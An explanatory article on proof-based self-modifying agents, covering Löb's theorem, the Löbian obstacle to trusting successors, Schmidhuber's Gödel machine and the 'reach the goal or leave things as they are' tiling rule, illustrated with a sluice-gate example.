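# Acting only when provably no worse than the default: decision rules for self-modifying agents

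## Background: agents that need a proof before they act

A proof-based agent is a theoretical model of an artificial agent that takes an action only when it has a mathematical proof that the action is acceptable. Researchers use such models to study self-modification. An agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents could ruin its own goals with a single bad rewrite, and a proof is a stricter safeguard than a good record in tests. An early example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself. In 2013 and 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed several others. These agents need a default action to take when they have found no proof that another action is acceptable. Some may depart from the default only after proving that doing so will turn out no worse.

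The models are idealized, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend it as a starting point because an agent that wants very high confidence in some property of its future source code will probably use some kind of formal proof, and because they expect agents that reason without proofs to face similar difficulties. The idea of requiring proofs has also returned in software research, where Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in program verification and large language models makes it worth requiring self-modifying software to supply a proof with each modification.

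### An untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier

Checking a proof is easier than finding a good action. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a short program can check it without any information about how it was found. Proof-based agents therefore have two parts. A suggester proposes an action together with a proof, and a verifier checks the proof before the agent acts. Designers can make the suggester as complex as they like without having to trust it, because the verifier is simple enough to trust.

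Take an agent that works the sluice gate of a reservoir. It reads the water level, its observation o, and must choose a setting for the gate, its action a. Its fallback policy, written π_fb, assigns a default action π_fb(o) to every observation. Here that might be to leave the gate where it is. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, one decision runs as follows:

1. The suggester receives o and returns either an error value or an action a with a purported proof.
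2. The verifier checks that the proof is valid and that it proves the target theorem, the sentence that the agent must prove before it may take a.
3. If the proof passes, the agent takes a. If it does not, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent takes π_fb(o).

The agent needs a default because the search for a proof may fail. There may be no proof, or the shortest one may be too long to find before the water rises, and no general procedure can tell in every case whether a proof exists. The gate will be at some setting in the meantime, so the designers have to choose one. Fallenstein and Soares propose starting with "do nothing", which is unlikely to destroy the world. They borrow a phrase from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the system beneficial, and the default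 is meant to keep it from being destructive. This protection is only as good as the default, and when a flood is coming down the river, leaving the gate alone may be the worst choice available.

The content of the target theorem depends on the agent's decision rule. Most such rules compare expected utilities, where the expected utility EU(o, a) is the average value of the outcomes of taking a after observing o, weighted by their probabilities. A maximizing rule requires a proof that no other available action has a higher expected utility. A satisficing rule with a fixed threshold accepts any action that provably reaches a set level, say 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Satisficing against a default, which Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, calls meliorizing, accepts any action that provably does at least as well as the default action:

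EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, π_fb(o)).

A proof can show that one quantity is at least as large as another even if neither value has been calculated, so the agent needs only a definition of EU in the language of its proofs.

The argument that such an agent never does worse than its default has two cases. If the agent takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default. If it takes another action, its verifier has checked a proof that this action is at least as good. The argument is convincing, but it depends on the step from "there is a proof that the action is at least as good" to "the action is at least as good". People can safely take that step when reasoning about the agent, but nearly all the difficulty arises when the agent has to take it when reasoning about a copy of itself.

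### Proof, consistency and truth

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 is a theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory, is much stronger and suffices for most of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that provability is always relative to a particular theory. A sentence that is unprovable in one theory may be easy to prove in another.

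Proofs are strings of symbols, so we can code them as numbers and turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ", adding a subscript to name the theory when the choice matters. For example, □_PA(2 + 2 = 4) is a true sentence of arithmetic, and PA itself proves it. This coding lets an agent that reasons in a formal theory reason about proofs in that same theory, including those a later version of itself might find.

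A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. For PA, this is equivalent to ¬□_PA(0 = 1), because PA proves that 0 and 1 differ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory containing enough elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, including its own consistency.

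A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which is a stronger property than consistency. For example, adding the false axiom □_PA(0 = 1) to PA gives a theory that is consistent but not sound. It is consistent because a contradiction would amount to a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But an agent that relied on this theory could make a mistake. Suppose the suggester proposes to open the sluice gate as soon as a computer search through the proofs in PA finds one of 0 = 1. The verifier would receive a valid proof that the search will end, but the search would never end and the gate would stay shut.

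One would like to write "this theory is sound" as a single sentence inside the theory, but Tarski showed that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The nearest substitute is the reflection schema, a list of axioms with one entry for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ.

One entry in the list for PA is □_PA(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5, which is true because PA has no proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Fallenstein and Soares use a slightly stronger version that covers infinitely many cases at once: for every number n, if φ(n) is provable, then φ(n).

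No consistent theory of this strength can prove the whole schema about itself. When φ is 0 = 1, the entry is □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, this entry is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent, which the theory can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem extends the problem to ordinary entries, such as those about sluice gates, because it shows that the theory can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ.

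### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that are equivalent to their own provability: are they provable? Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", where T is PA or any theory that extends it in the usual way. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

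In other words, T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only where it already proves φ.

The Open Logic Project, a free textbook on logic, introduces the proof of Löb's theorem with a mock argument that Santa Claus exists. Let X be the sentence "if X is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose X is true. Then Santa Claus exists if X is true, and we have supposed that it is, so he exists. This shows that if X is true, Santa Claus exists, which is X itself. So X is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. There is no agreed way to block this argument in ordinary language. It is blocked in arithmetic because arithmetic has no predicate for "true", but arithmetic does have one for "provable", and Löb's proof runs the argument with that instead.

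The proof uses three facts about the box, known as the Löb conditions:

- (a) If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- (b) T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- (c) T ⊢ □A → □□A.

It also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma, which provides self-reference without relying on a notion of truth. For any φ, the lemma gives a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). L corresponds to X, and φ replaces the claim about Santa Claus. Assume T ⊢ □φ → φ. Then each line below is a theorem of T.

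1. L → (□L → φ). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by (a).
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), from line 3 by (b) again.
5. □L → □□L, by (c).
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. L, from line 7 and the other direction of the equivalence.
9. □L, from line 8 by (a).
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

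The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to pass from "φ is provable" to "φ", and it cannot reach φ without that step. Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence φ, including false ones. Gödel's second theorem is the case where φ is 0 = 1. The theorem proved here also implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove the entry about 2 + 2 = 5 given above, even though that entry is true.

### Trusting a successor

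Many MIRI papers cite Löb's theorem because, according to Patrick LaVictoire, it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives this explanation in announcing his introduction to the theorem. Self-modification is a case of this self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares treat a rewrite as an ordinary action, because every action in their model determines the agent's next internal state as well as its outward behavior. Even leaving the code unchanged is therefore a choice about which agent will exist at the next step. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent from the more traditional literature, assumes that its future versions will go on maximizing expected utility. A proof-based agent has to establish how its successor will behave, whether that successor is a separate machine or a modified version of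 itself.

Researchers hope that such agents will tile, meaning that an agent can approve a successor of nearly the same design, which can approve another, and so on. An agent that could not approve even a near-copy of itself would be unlikely to approve a real improvement. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses "tiling" more broadly, for any properties that agents maintain over time.

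The approval cannot rest on a forecast of everything the successor will do. If the parent could predict each of the successor's actions, the successor would be no cleverer than the parent, and there would be little point in building it. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers could not foresee its exact moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, so they could justifiably conclude that it would play to win. Under the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, a parent should reason about its successor's actions only in general terms, by proving statements of the form "for every action, if the successor takes it, then ...".

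Now let the sluice-gate agent, whose verifier accepts proofs in T, consider installing a successor with a faster suggester and the same verifier. Let x stand for any pairing of a future water level with a gate setting, and write Good(x) for "that setting is acceptable at that level". By inspecting the successor's code, the parent can prove that whenever the successor departs from its default, □Good(x) holds for the setting it chooses. What the parent needs is Good(x) itself. The missing link is

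for every x, □Good(x) → Good(x),

and that is the reflection schema for T, applied to gate settings.

Suppose T did prove the missing link. T can verify that a proof that every x is good can be turned into a proof for each particular x. So T would prove that if "every x is good" is provable, then every x is good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every x is good. The parent could therefore trust the successor's verifier only if it could already prove that every gate setting is acceptable at every water level, which would make the verifier unnecessary. The link is trivial for any single setting that the parent has itself proved acceptable, but relying on such cases would require the parent to know beforehand which settings the successor will choose, and the Vingean principle is meant to avoid that requirement.

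The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent theory cannot prove its own reflection schema, so an agent cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same theory. The agent's designers, who believe that the theory is sound, can see from outside that the successor is as safe as its parent. But the parent has no proof of this, and its own rule forbids it to act without one.

Adding the missing axioms to T does not help if they are meant to cover the enlarged theory too, because that theory is then inconsistent and the verifier will accept any action. A parent can, however, trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. For example, a parent that uses PA plus the reflection schema for PA can trust a successor that uses PA, because the schema is among the parent's axioms. The parent's theory is sound if PA is. But the successor can then prove less than its parent could, and any successor it builds on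 the same terms must use a still weaker theory.

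## The Gödel machine: rewriting only when it beats carrying on

Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine. His *Gödel Machines* (2003, revised until 2006) presents it as a general problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

When the sluice-gate agent finds no proof, it defaults to a setting of the gate, whereas a Gödel machine leaves its program unchanged and keeps searching. Schmidhuber's claim that the machine's rewrites are optimal depends on this default, and so does the main objection to the design.

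### The program and the proof searcher

The machine runs in discrete time steps from 1 to T, the end of its life, and may not know T in advance. Its entire memory at time t is a string of bits, the state s(t), and Env(t) is the state of its environment. Part of s is the software p, which starts with two components that run in parallel. An ordinary problem solver, e(1), deals with the environment, perhaps poorly, while a proof searcher looks for improvements to p.

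A utility function u defines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's main example is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, "time" is the current step, and E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ that describes how the environment reacts. The machine may have only a set of candidates for μ. Because u covers the machine's whole remaining life, it accounts for the reward the machine might have earned in the time it spends on proofs. Designers can choose a different function, such as worst-case reward, provided they can define it formally.

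The machine's proofs use a formal theory A. Its axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes s, what the rewards and costs are, what the designers know about the environment, and how probabilities work. They also describe the initial contents of memory, including p. A program can contain such a description of itself because it can print its own text.

The searcher builds proofs by running small programs called proof techniques, which can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, for example, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Every line therefore follows from what the machine has already accepted and needs no separate validity check. In the terms used above, the proof techniques are the untrusted suggester, and the fixed instructions are the verifier. Another instruction turns an observation into a theorem. If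 the machine reads bits 6 to 9 of its memory at step 7,775,555 and finds 1001, it can add that fact to the proof without deriving it from the initial state. It must first make sure that reading those bits will not change them.

The searcher gives each proof technique w a probability P(w), with shorter programs more probable. In phase i it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i, for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/8 first runs in phase 3, for up to one step, and in phase 10 it runs for up to 128 steps. If some technique w can find proofs of difficulty k in f(k) steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of f(k) steps, but the constant grows with 1/P(w) and can be enormous.

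Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a computable relative of AIXI, also begins by searching through proofs. Its search procedure is fixed, so it can never reduce its own enormous constants. The Gödel machine's searcher is part of p, and the machine can replace it with a faster one if it can prove that doing so is better than carrying on. Schmidhuber also imagines more drastic changes. A machine with a known lifespan of 100 years might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If the best behavior is to repeat one action forever, the machine might delete its proof searcher. It may even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

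### The switch and the target theorem

A proof technique stores its proposed rewrite as a program, switchprog, which may overwrite the whole of p. The machine runs switchprog only after proving a target theorem. In Schmidhuber's notation, this is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a bit of memory that starts at 0. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1') is the machine's state at time t₁ with that bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left side is therefore the expected utility of running switchprog at t₁, and the right side is the expected utility of not running it.

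An instruction named check() connects the theorem to the rewrite:

1. It tests whether the last line of the current proof has the form of the target theorem.
2. It tests whether there is still time to set the switchbit before t₁. If not, it exits and the search continues.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1, which no other instruction can do.
4. It waits until t₁ has passed, then hands control to switchprog.

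The theorem refers to a time slightly in the future because checking takes time, and the machine's situation may change meanwhile.

If the switchbit stays at 0, p carries on, which is the default action. The problem solver continues to act, and the searcher continues to look for other rewrites, any of which the machine may run later. Predicting the outcome of the default therefore requires knowing what the searcher will find.

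Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then changes itself as soon as it can prove that doing so is no worse than continuing to search. This is a meliorizing rule with continued search as the default.

### The argument for global optimality

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to rule out greedy behavior, in which the machine accepts the first provable improvement for a small gain now and misses a larger one later. According to the theorem, if A is consistent and the machine has proved the target theorem for some switchprog, then running that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

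The proof starts from the machine's two options at t₁, which are to run the present switchprog or keep searching. The value of searching includes every rewrite that the searcher would later find, perhaps infinitely many. If one of these were worth waiting for, the right side of the target theorem would be at least as large as the left. The machine then could not have proved that the left side was larger, assuming that A is consistent.

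Suppose a Gödel machine controls the sluice gate, with utilities between 0 and 1. Its searcher has found a rewrite worth 0.6 that would end the search permanently. If the machine carried on, it would find a rewrite worth 0.8 an hour later, but the delay would reduce its value by 0.05. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. If the first rewrite instead only doubled the searcher's speed, the better rewrite would arrive after half an hour and the loss would be 0.025. Switching to the faster searcher would then be worth 0.775, more than the 0.75 from carrying on, so the target theorem would be true.

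The machine therefore needs no special rule for improving the way it improves itself. In Schmidhuber's phrase, all the "meta-levels" collapse into one. He gives the same answer to the worry that a first rewrite might lead to destructive ones. The utility of the first rewrite already includes the effects of all the rewrites that follow from it.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that "globally optimal" has a restricted meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite with what the machine's own searcher would find, given its axioms and remaining time. Suppose a rewrite worth 0.3 deletes the searcher, while a program worth 0.9 exists that the searcher would not find before the machine's life ended. If waiting is worth 0.2, the rewrite counts as globally optimal. The theorem also covers only accepted rewrites, so it holds trivially for a machine that never accepts any. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff,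 whose 2013 paper on tiling agents described the Löbian obstacle, doubted that swapping one program for a provably better one guarantees global optimality.

The proof also needs A to be sound, at least for target theorems, rather than just consistent. A consistent theory can still prove false theorems. If A proves a false target theorem, A is inconsistent only if it also proves the theorem's negation. It will do so when a finite calculation can settle which utility is larger, but otherwise it may not.

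### The default is another proof checker

Fallenstein and Soares applied the Löbian obstacle to the Gödel machine in 2014. They describe the machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback policy turns it into another suggester and verifier with the same kind of fallback policy. They treat doing nothing as a special case in which the machine rewrites itself into an identical one.

The Löbian obstacle affects the left side of the target theorem whenever switchprog installs a new Gödel machine that uses A. The present machine could install only successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable. A rewrite that installs a simple program without a proof checker avoids the problem.

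Even such a rewrite has to beat the right side, and here their argument is new:

1. To run switchprog, the machine must prove that running it is strictly better than carrying on.
2. If the machine carries on, it will still be a proof checker that uses A. The value of carrying on depends on which programs this checker will accept.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove in A that A is consistent.
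4. If A were inconsistent, it would prove the target theorem for every program, so the checker would accept whatever the searcher offered with a proof built on the contradiction.
5. The searcher might happen to offer an optimal program, and the machine cannot rule this out.
6. The machine therefore cannot prove that carrying on is worth less than the best possible outcome, so it cannot prove that switchprog is strictly better.

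An inconsistent proof checker blocks the rewrite here because it could accept something very good if the machine carries on, rather than because of the usual worry that it could accept something terrible.

We can make the argument exact by adding an assumption. Let D be the value of carrying on, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose A proves that a contradiction would lead to the best outcome:

□(0 = 1) → D = 1.

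Suppose A also proves D < 0.9. Then A proves that D is not 1, and therefore that 0 = 1 is not provable. A has then proved its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if A is consistent, it does not prove D < 0.9. The same reasoning excludes every other bound below 1.

The added assumption is stronger than the one in step 5, where the machine fails to rule out the lucky accident. A machine could rule it out if its searcher could offer only programs from a short list and the machine could prove that each was worth less than 0.9. A contradiction could then lead to nothing better than the best program on the list. Schmidhuber's searcher has no such list, because it is meant to find any useful program. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect a general Gödel machine to get stuck, though it doesn't prove that every possible one will.

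### A rewrite worth 0.9

Suppose the sluice-gate machine finds a rewrite that replaces its entire program with a fixed timetable for the gate. The timetable involves no proofs, so the machine can calculate its value from the axioms about the river, and proves that it is 0.9. Suppose also that A is in fact consistent and that the searcher would find nothing else in time, so carrying on is worth only 0.2.

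The target theorem amounts to 0.9 > 0.2, which is true, but the machine has no proof that carrying on is worth 0.2. To accept the rewrite, it needs a proof that D, the value of carrying on, is below 0.9, and the only bound it has is the top of the scale, D ≤ 1. The rewrite therefore stays blocked, and the poor initial program still controls the gate. The relaxed target theorem hardly helps. It would admit a rewrite provably worth 1, since D can't exceed 1, but it would still block this one.

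If the machine's default is instead to leave the gate shut and let the reservoir overflow, with a known value of 0, the comparison becomes 0.9 > 0. The machine can check this by simple arithmetic, without proving anything about its own future reasoning, so it accepts the timetable.

With a default worth 0, the machine loses its optimality argument, because it would accept a timetable worth 0.1 just as readily if it found that one first. Schmidhuber's machine is supposed to wait for something better, because the value of waiting includes the better rewrites still to come. Including those future rewrites is also what makes the value of waiting so hard to bound.

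Giving the machine a proof that its future checker is consistent would not be enough. A designer could arrange this by having the future checker use a weaker theory than the present one, and the machine could then rule out the lucky contradiction. But D might still be high, because a good searcher with a sound theory may well find a program worth 0.95. To prove that D is below 0.9, the machine would have to show that its searcher will find nothing of the kind. That means predicting a capable reasoner's discoveries in detail, which we should not expect to be possible, given the Vingean principle. If anything, trust in the checker makes this proof harder, because a machine that knows its future self will accept only real improvements has a reason to think that carrying on is worth more.

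### When delay is costly

Schmidhuber maintains that some target theorems have short proofs. In one of his examples, the initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), which goes through a very long set-up phase before it earns any reward. The best possible behavior in this environment is to press a lever repeatedly. He argues that a simple set of axioms would allow a short proof that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

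This example seems to survive the objection. No behavior earns more reward than pressing the lever, and a machine that carries on loses at least a moment's reward, even if it accepts a perfect program immediately afterwards. As long as the switch is quick, the machine can prove this from its axioms about hardware and rewards, without assuming that A is consistent.

The sluice-gate machine could use the same reasoning if the river were rising. Suppose it can prove that carrying on would lose at least 0.05 through delay, whatever the searcher found afterwards. Then D is at most 0.95, and the rewrite worth 0.9 is still blocked. If it can prove a loss of at least 0.15, D is at most 0.85 and the rewrite passes.

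| Default | What the machine can prove about its value | Does a rewrite worth 0.9 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | At most 1 | No |
| Keep searching, at a provable cost of 0.05 | At most 0.95 | No |
| Keep searching, at a provable cost of 0.15 | At most 0.85 | Yes |
| A fixed action of known value 0 | Exactly 0 | Yes |

Fallenstein and Soares therefore slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the machine cannot prove any action strictly better than its default. It can do so for rewrites that provably come close to the best possible outcome, closer than any delayed rewrite could, but few real improvements meet that condition.

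Another of Schmidhuber's examples is less secure. An agent run by a Gödel machine has an empty fridge, and it will go hungry unless it sets off now, because the shops close in half an hour. He suggests that the machine can prove the advantage of a very limited rewrite that sends the agent to the supermarket and leaves every less urgent decision for later. Without the rewrite, the agent provably misses dinner. But the utility function covers the rest of the machine's lifetime, and the machine will still be checking proofs after the shops close, whether or not the agent has eaten. If A is inconsistent, the machine might go on to accept a ruinous program if the agent has eaten and an optimal one if it hasn't. A person would dismiss this possibility as too remote to matter, but the machine can't, because it has probabilities only for the environment and none for its own axioms contradicting each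 other.

Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the negligible time the change takes, since a proof can compare two utilities without calculating either. This would be a promising way around the objection if the faster machine did exactly what the slower one would have done, only sooner. A contradiction in A would then affect both machines alike, and the proof would not have to exclude it. But a faster machine also gets further in its search before its life ends, so it may reach a proof that the slower machine would never have reached, and rewrite itself as a result. To show that this will do no harm, the present machine has to trust proofs in A, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

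### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber's group also tried to implement the design in software, work that includes Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's conference paper *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). Steunebrink, then a postdoctoral researcher in the group, explained in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that the project was still unfinished.

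Steunebrink's version has a Solver, which does useful work, and a Searcher, which looks for provably beneficial changes. A Scheduler divides the computer's time between them, and the Searcher can modify all three. The version runs on Sleight, a programming system he had written in which code can inspect and alter itself while running. Sleight divides the machine's operation into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gives an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million opportunities a second to inspect itself. A process can cripple itself by modifying its own code, but it cannot crash the underlying system.

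Steunebrink regarded this part of the problem as solved. The remaining task was to describe the system's rules of operation inside a program the system was itself running, so that a theorem prover could reason about them. Theorem provers normally depend on their subject staying unchanged while they run, but here the subject would include the running prover. He named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle and was consulting MIRI on the project. He did not explain how the Searcher would put an upper bound on the value of carrying on. Later systems that took up the name, such as *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), test their rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving them useful.

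The interview took place before Fallenstein and Soares published their objection, and Schmidhuber's group does not appear to have replied since. The closest thing to an answer is in the 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper, where he responds to questions about undecidability. He writes that a Gödel machine will ignore an improvement if it cannot prove that the improvement is useful, and that humans can't do much in such cases either. He also argues that famous results about undecidable properties of programs matter little here, because they concern infinite domains and the machine will meet only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

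The point about a limited life partly answers the objection. If the machine's lifespan and possible inputs are finite, and the axioms describe the environment fully enough, then a finite calculation gives the value of carrying on. The machine could in principle prove that value by simulating itself step by step, without assuming anything about consistency. But without some shortcut, the simulation would take at least as long as the life it simulated, so the proof would come too late to use.

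The comparison with humans is weaker. Designers who believe that A is consistent can disregard the lucky contradiction when they compare the timetable with carrying on, but the machine cannot. If the objection is right, the machine will also miss more than an occasional improvement whose value is undecidable. It will miss nearly every improvement that falls short of perfection, including some that its designers would have approved at once.

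## Reach the goal or leave things as they are: the rule of 2013

A Gödel machine gets stuck because it has to prove that its default is worth less than the proposed rewrite. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) do not make this comparison, at least in the simple model at the start of the paper. They distinguish outcomes only by whether they achieve a goal G. Their world is deterministic and they know how it works.

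The simplest such agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal G. This rule works well for an agent on its own but fails for one that wants to build a successor, because the successor may never find a proof and so may never act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to prove only that its action will lead either to G or to the default outcome ∅, the state of the world if no agent interferes.

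### Two registers

In one of their examples, the agent can write numbers into two registers (small units of computer memory). If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent gets $20. If it leaves the registers untouched, it gets $0. Any other result costs it $1000. Here G is a correct pair of numbers and ∅ is a pair of untouched registers.

The answer is 2 and 6. An agent that follows the simplest rule writes nothing until it has proved that these numbers meet both conditions, and then it writes them. The proof takes one addition and one multiplication.

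Suppose a parent builds a successor to solve the puzzle. By reading the successor's program, the parent can prove that the successor will write only numbers it has proved correct, but not that it will find any. For all the parent knows, the puzzle may have no solution. If the required product were 20, for example, no real numbers would work, because two numbers with a sum of 8 have a product of at most 16. Even when there is a solution, the successor's search may miss it. The parent can therefore expect to prove only that the registers will end up either correct or unchanged.

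A parent that required a proof of G would have to refuse. It would give up a risk-free chance of $20, since the successor's worst result is $0.

The penalty is why the successor should need a proof. One wrong answer costs as much as fifty correct answers earn, so an agent that wrote unchecked guesses would make money only if it were right more than 98% of the time. Because the rule doesn't use probabilities, the agent also rejects a guess that is 99.9% likely to be right, even though that guess would earn nearly $19 on average.

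### The derivation

Do(b) means "the agent takes action b", and "build" is the parent's action of building the successor. Both agents reason in the same theory T. We assume for now that the parent can infer φ from "φ is provable in T". Löb's theorem rules this out as a general principle, but we grant it to show that the parent would still have difficulty with the default even if it could trust its successor's proofs.

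Start with two agents that both follow the simplest rule.

1. The successor takes an action b only if T ⊢ Do(b) → G.
2. The parent takes an action a only if T ⊢ Do(a) → G. To build the successor, it therefore needs a proof of Do(build) → G.
3. From the successor's program, the parent proves Do(build) → for every b, (Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G)).
4. Trust in T removes the box, which leaves Do(build) → for every b, (Do(b) → G).
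5. The parent also proves what happens if the successor is idle: Do(build) → (if the successor takes no action, then ∅).
6. The successor either takes some action or takes none, so lines 4 and 5 together give Do(build) → (∅ ∨ G).

Line 6 is weaker than what line 2 requires, because the parent has no proof that the successor will act. More trust in the successor would not help, since line 4 already assumes that everything the successor proves is true. Line 4 only describes what follows if the successor acts, so it holds even for a successor that never does anything.

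Yudkowsky and Herreshoff change the parent's rule to fit what it can prove:

7. The parent takes an action a only if T ⊢ Do(a) → (∅ ∨ G).

Line 6 satisfies this rule, so the parent may now build the successor. But the two agents no longer have the same design, because the successor still has to prove G outright. For the agents to tile, a parent that follows line 7 must be able to approve a successor that also follows line 7. So we have to repeat the argument with both agents following the new rule.

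8. From the program of this new successor, the parent proves Do(build) → for every b, (Do(b) → □(Do(b) → (∅ ∨ G))).
9. Trust in T again removes the box: Do(build) → for every b, (Do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)).
10. If the successor acts, line 9 gives ∅ ∨ G. If it takes no action, line 5 gives ∅. Either way, Do(build) → (∅ ∨ G).

This is the proof that line 7 requires. The successor might do nothing, which adds "or ∅" to whatever its actions would achieve. This addition weakens G, which is why the simplest rule does not pass from parent to successor, but it does not change "∅ or G", because "∅ or (∅ or G)" means the same thing. The successor can therefore approve its own successor by the same ten lines, and the chain can be any length. The parent has the same guarantee that the numbers will be correct or absent, however many agents stand between it and the registers.

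The guarantee still depends on the trust assumed in lines 4 and 9. The register puzzle makes this easy to overlook, because the successor could add and multiply the numbers instead of searching for a formal proof about them. The parent could then verify the arithmetic routine and conclude that any numbers the successor writes are correct, without assuming that T is sound. Few goals have a routine for checking whether an action achieves them. The Löbian obstacle blocks line 9 for other goals, and changing G to "∅ or G" does not remove it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff address this obstacle separately, and one of their partial remedies limits the number of steps for which the rule is meant to hold.

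### What the parent proves about the default

Only line 5 concerns the default, and it contains no values. The parent proves that ∅ will follow if it builds the successor and the successor does nothing, but not that ∅ is good, or better or worse than anything else.

The objection to the Gödel machine therefore does not apply here, because a parent that follows the "∅ or G" rule needs no upper limit on the value of its default. The possibility that an idle successor might have done something excellent does not count against building it.

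Line 5 still has to be proved, because building a successor itself interferes with the world. For example, the parent might load the successor's program into a stretch of memory that includes one of the registers. The result would then cost $1000 even if the successor did nothing, because loading the program would have touched the register. In this case line 5 is false, so a sound theory will not prove it.

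The designers also have to say what counts as ∅. A successor takes up memory and uses electricity, so ∅ cannot require a world exactly like the one in which the parent did nothing. In the register example, these side effects don't matter because ∅ concerns only the contents of the two registers. For an agent with more influence on its surroundings, someone has to decide which side effects to ignore. No successor will qualify if the definition is too strict, but a loose one lets the agent do real damage and still count the outcome as ∅. The world can also change under ∅. For a reservoir in a flood, the default outcome includes all the water that comes down the river while the gate stays where it is.

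The proofs depend little on the value of ∅. If the payoff for leaving the registers untouched changed from $0 to a loss of $5000, all ten lines would still hold, because none of them involves money. The parent would still be allowed to build a successor that finds no answer, even though leaving the registers untouched would now lose five times as much as a wrong answer. The successor would do better to write any numbers at all, but its rule forbids this.

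The designers thus assume, before the agent starts to reason, that the default is harmless. This is reasonable for the registers, where the rules of the game fix the payoff at $0, but not for the sluice gate in a flood. No proof the agent produces under this rule would reveal the difference. The rule also treats ∅ as no worse than G, so it permits a successor that never acts, or a whole chain of such successors.

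### Proving that the successor will act

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) kept the simplest rule and filled its gap by also requiring the parent to prove that the successor, once built, will take some action. This result replaces line 5 of the derivation and, together with line 4, yields G without reference to a default.

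A parent can sometimes prove this. Weaver mentions, for example, a goal that brute force is known to achieve, where the successor's job is to look for a more efficient method. Suppose the parent knows that the register puzzle has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. Only nine ordered pairs of such numbers sum to 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0. Without working out which pair is correct, the parent can then prove that a successor that tries them in turn will reach a correct pair and write it.

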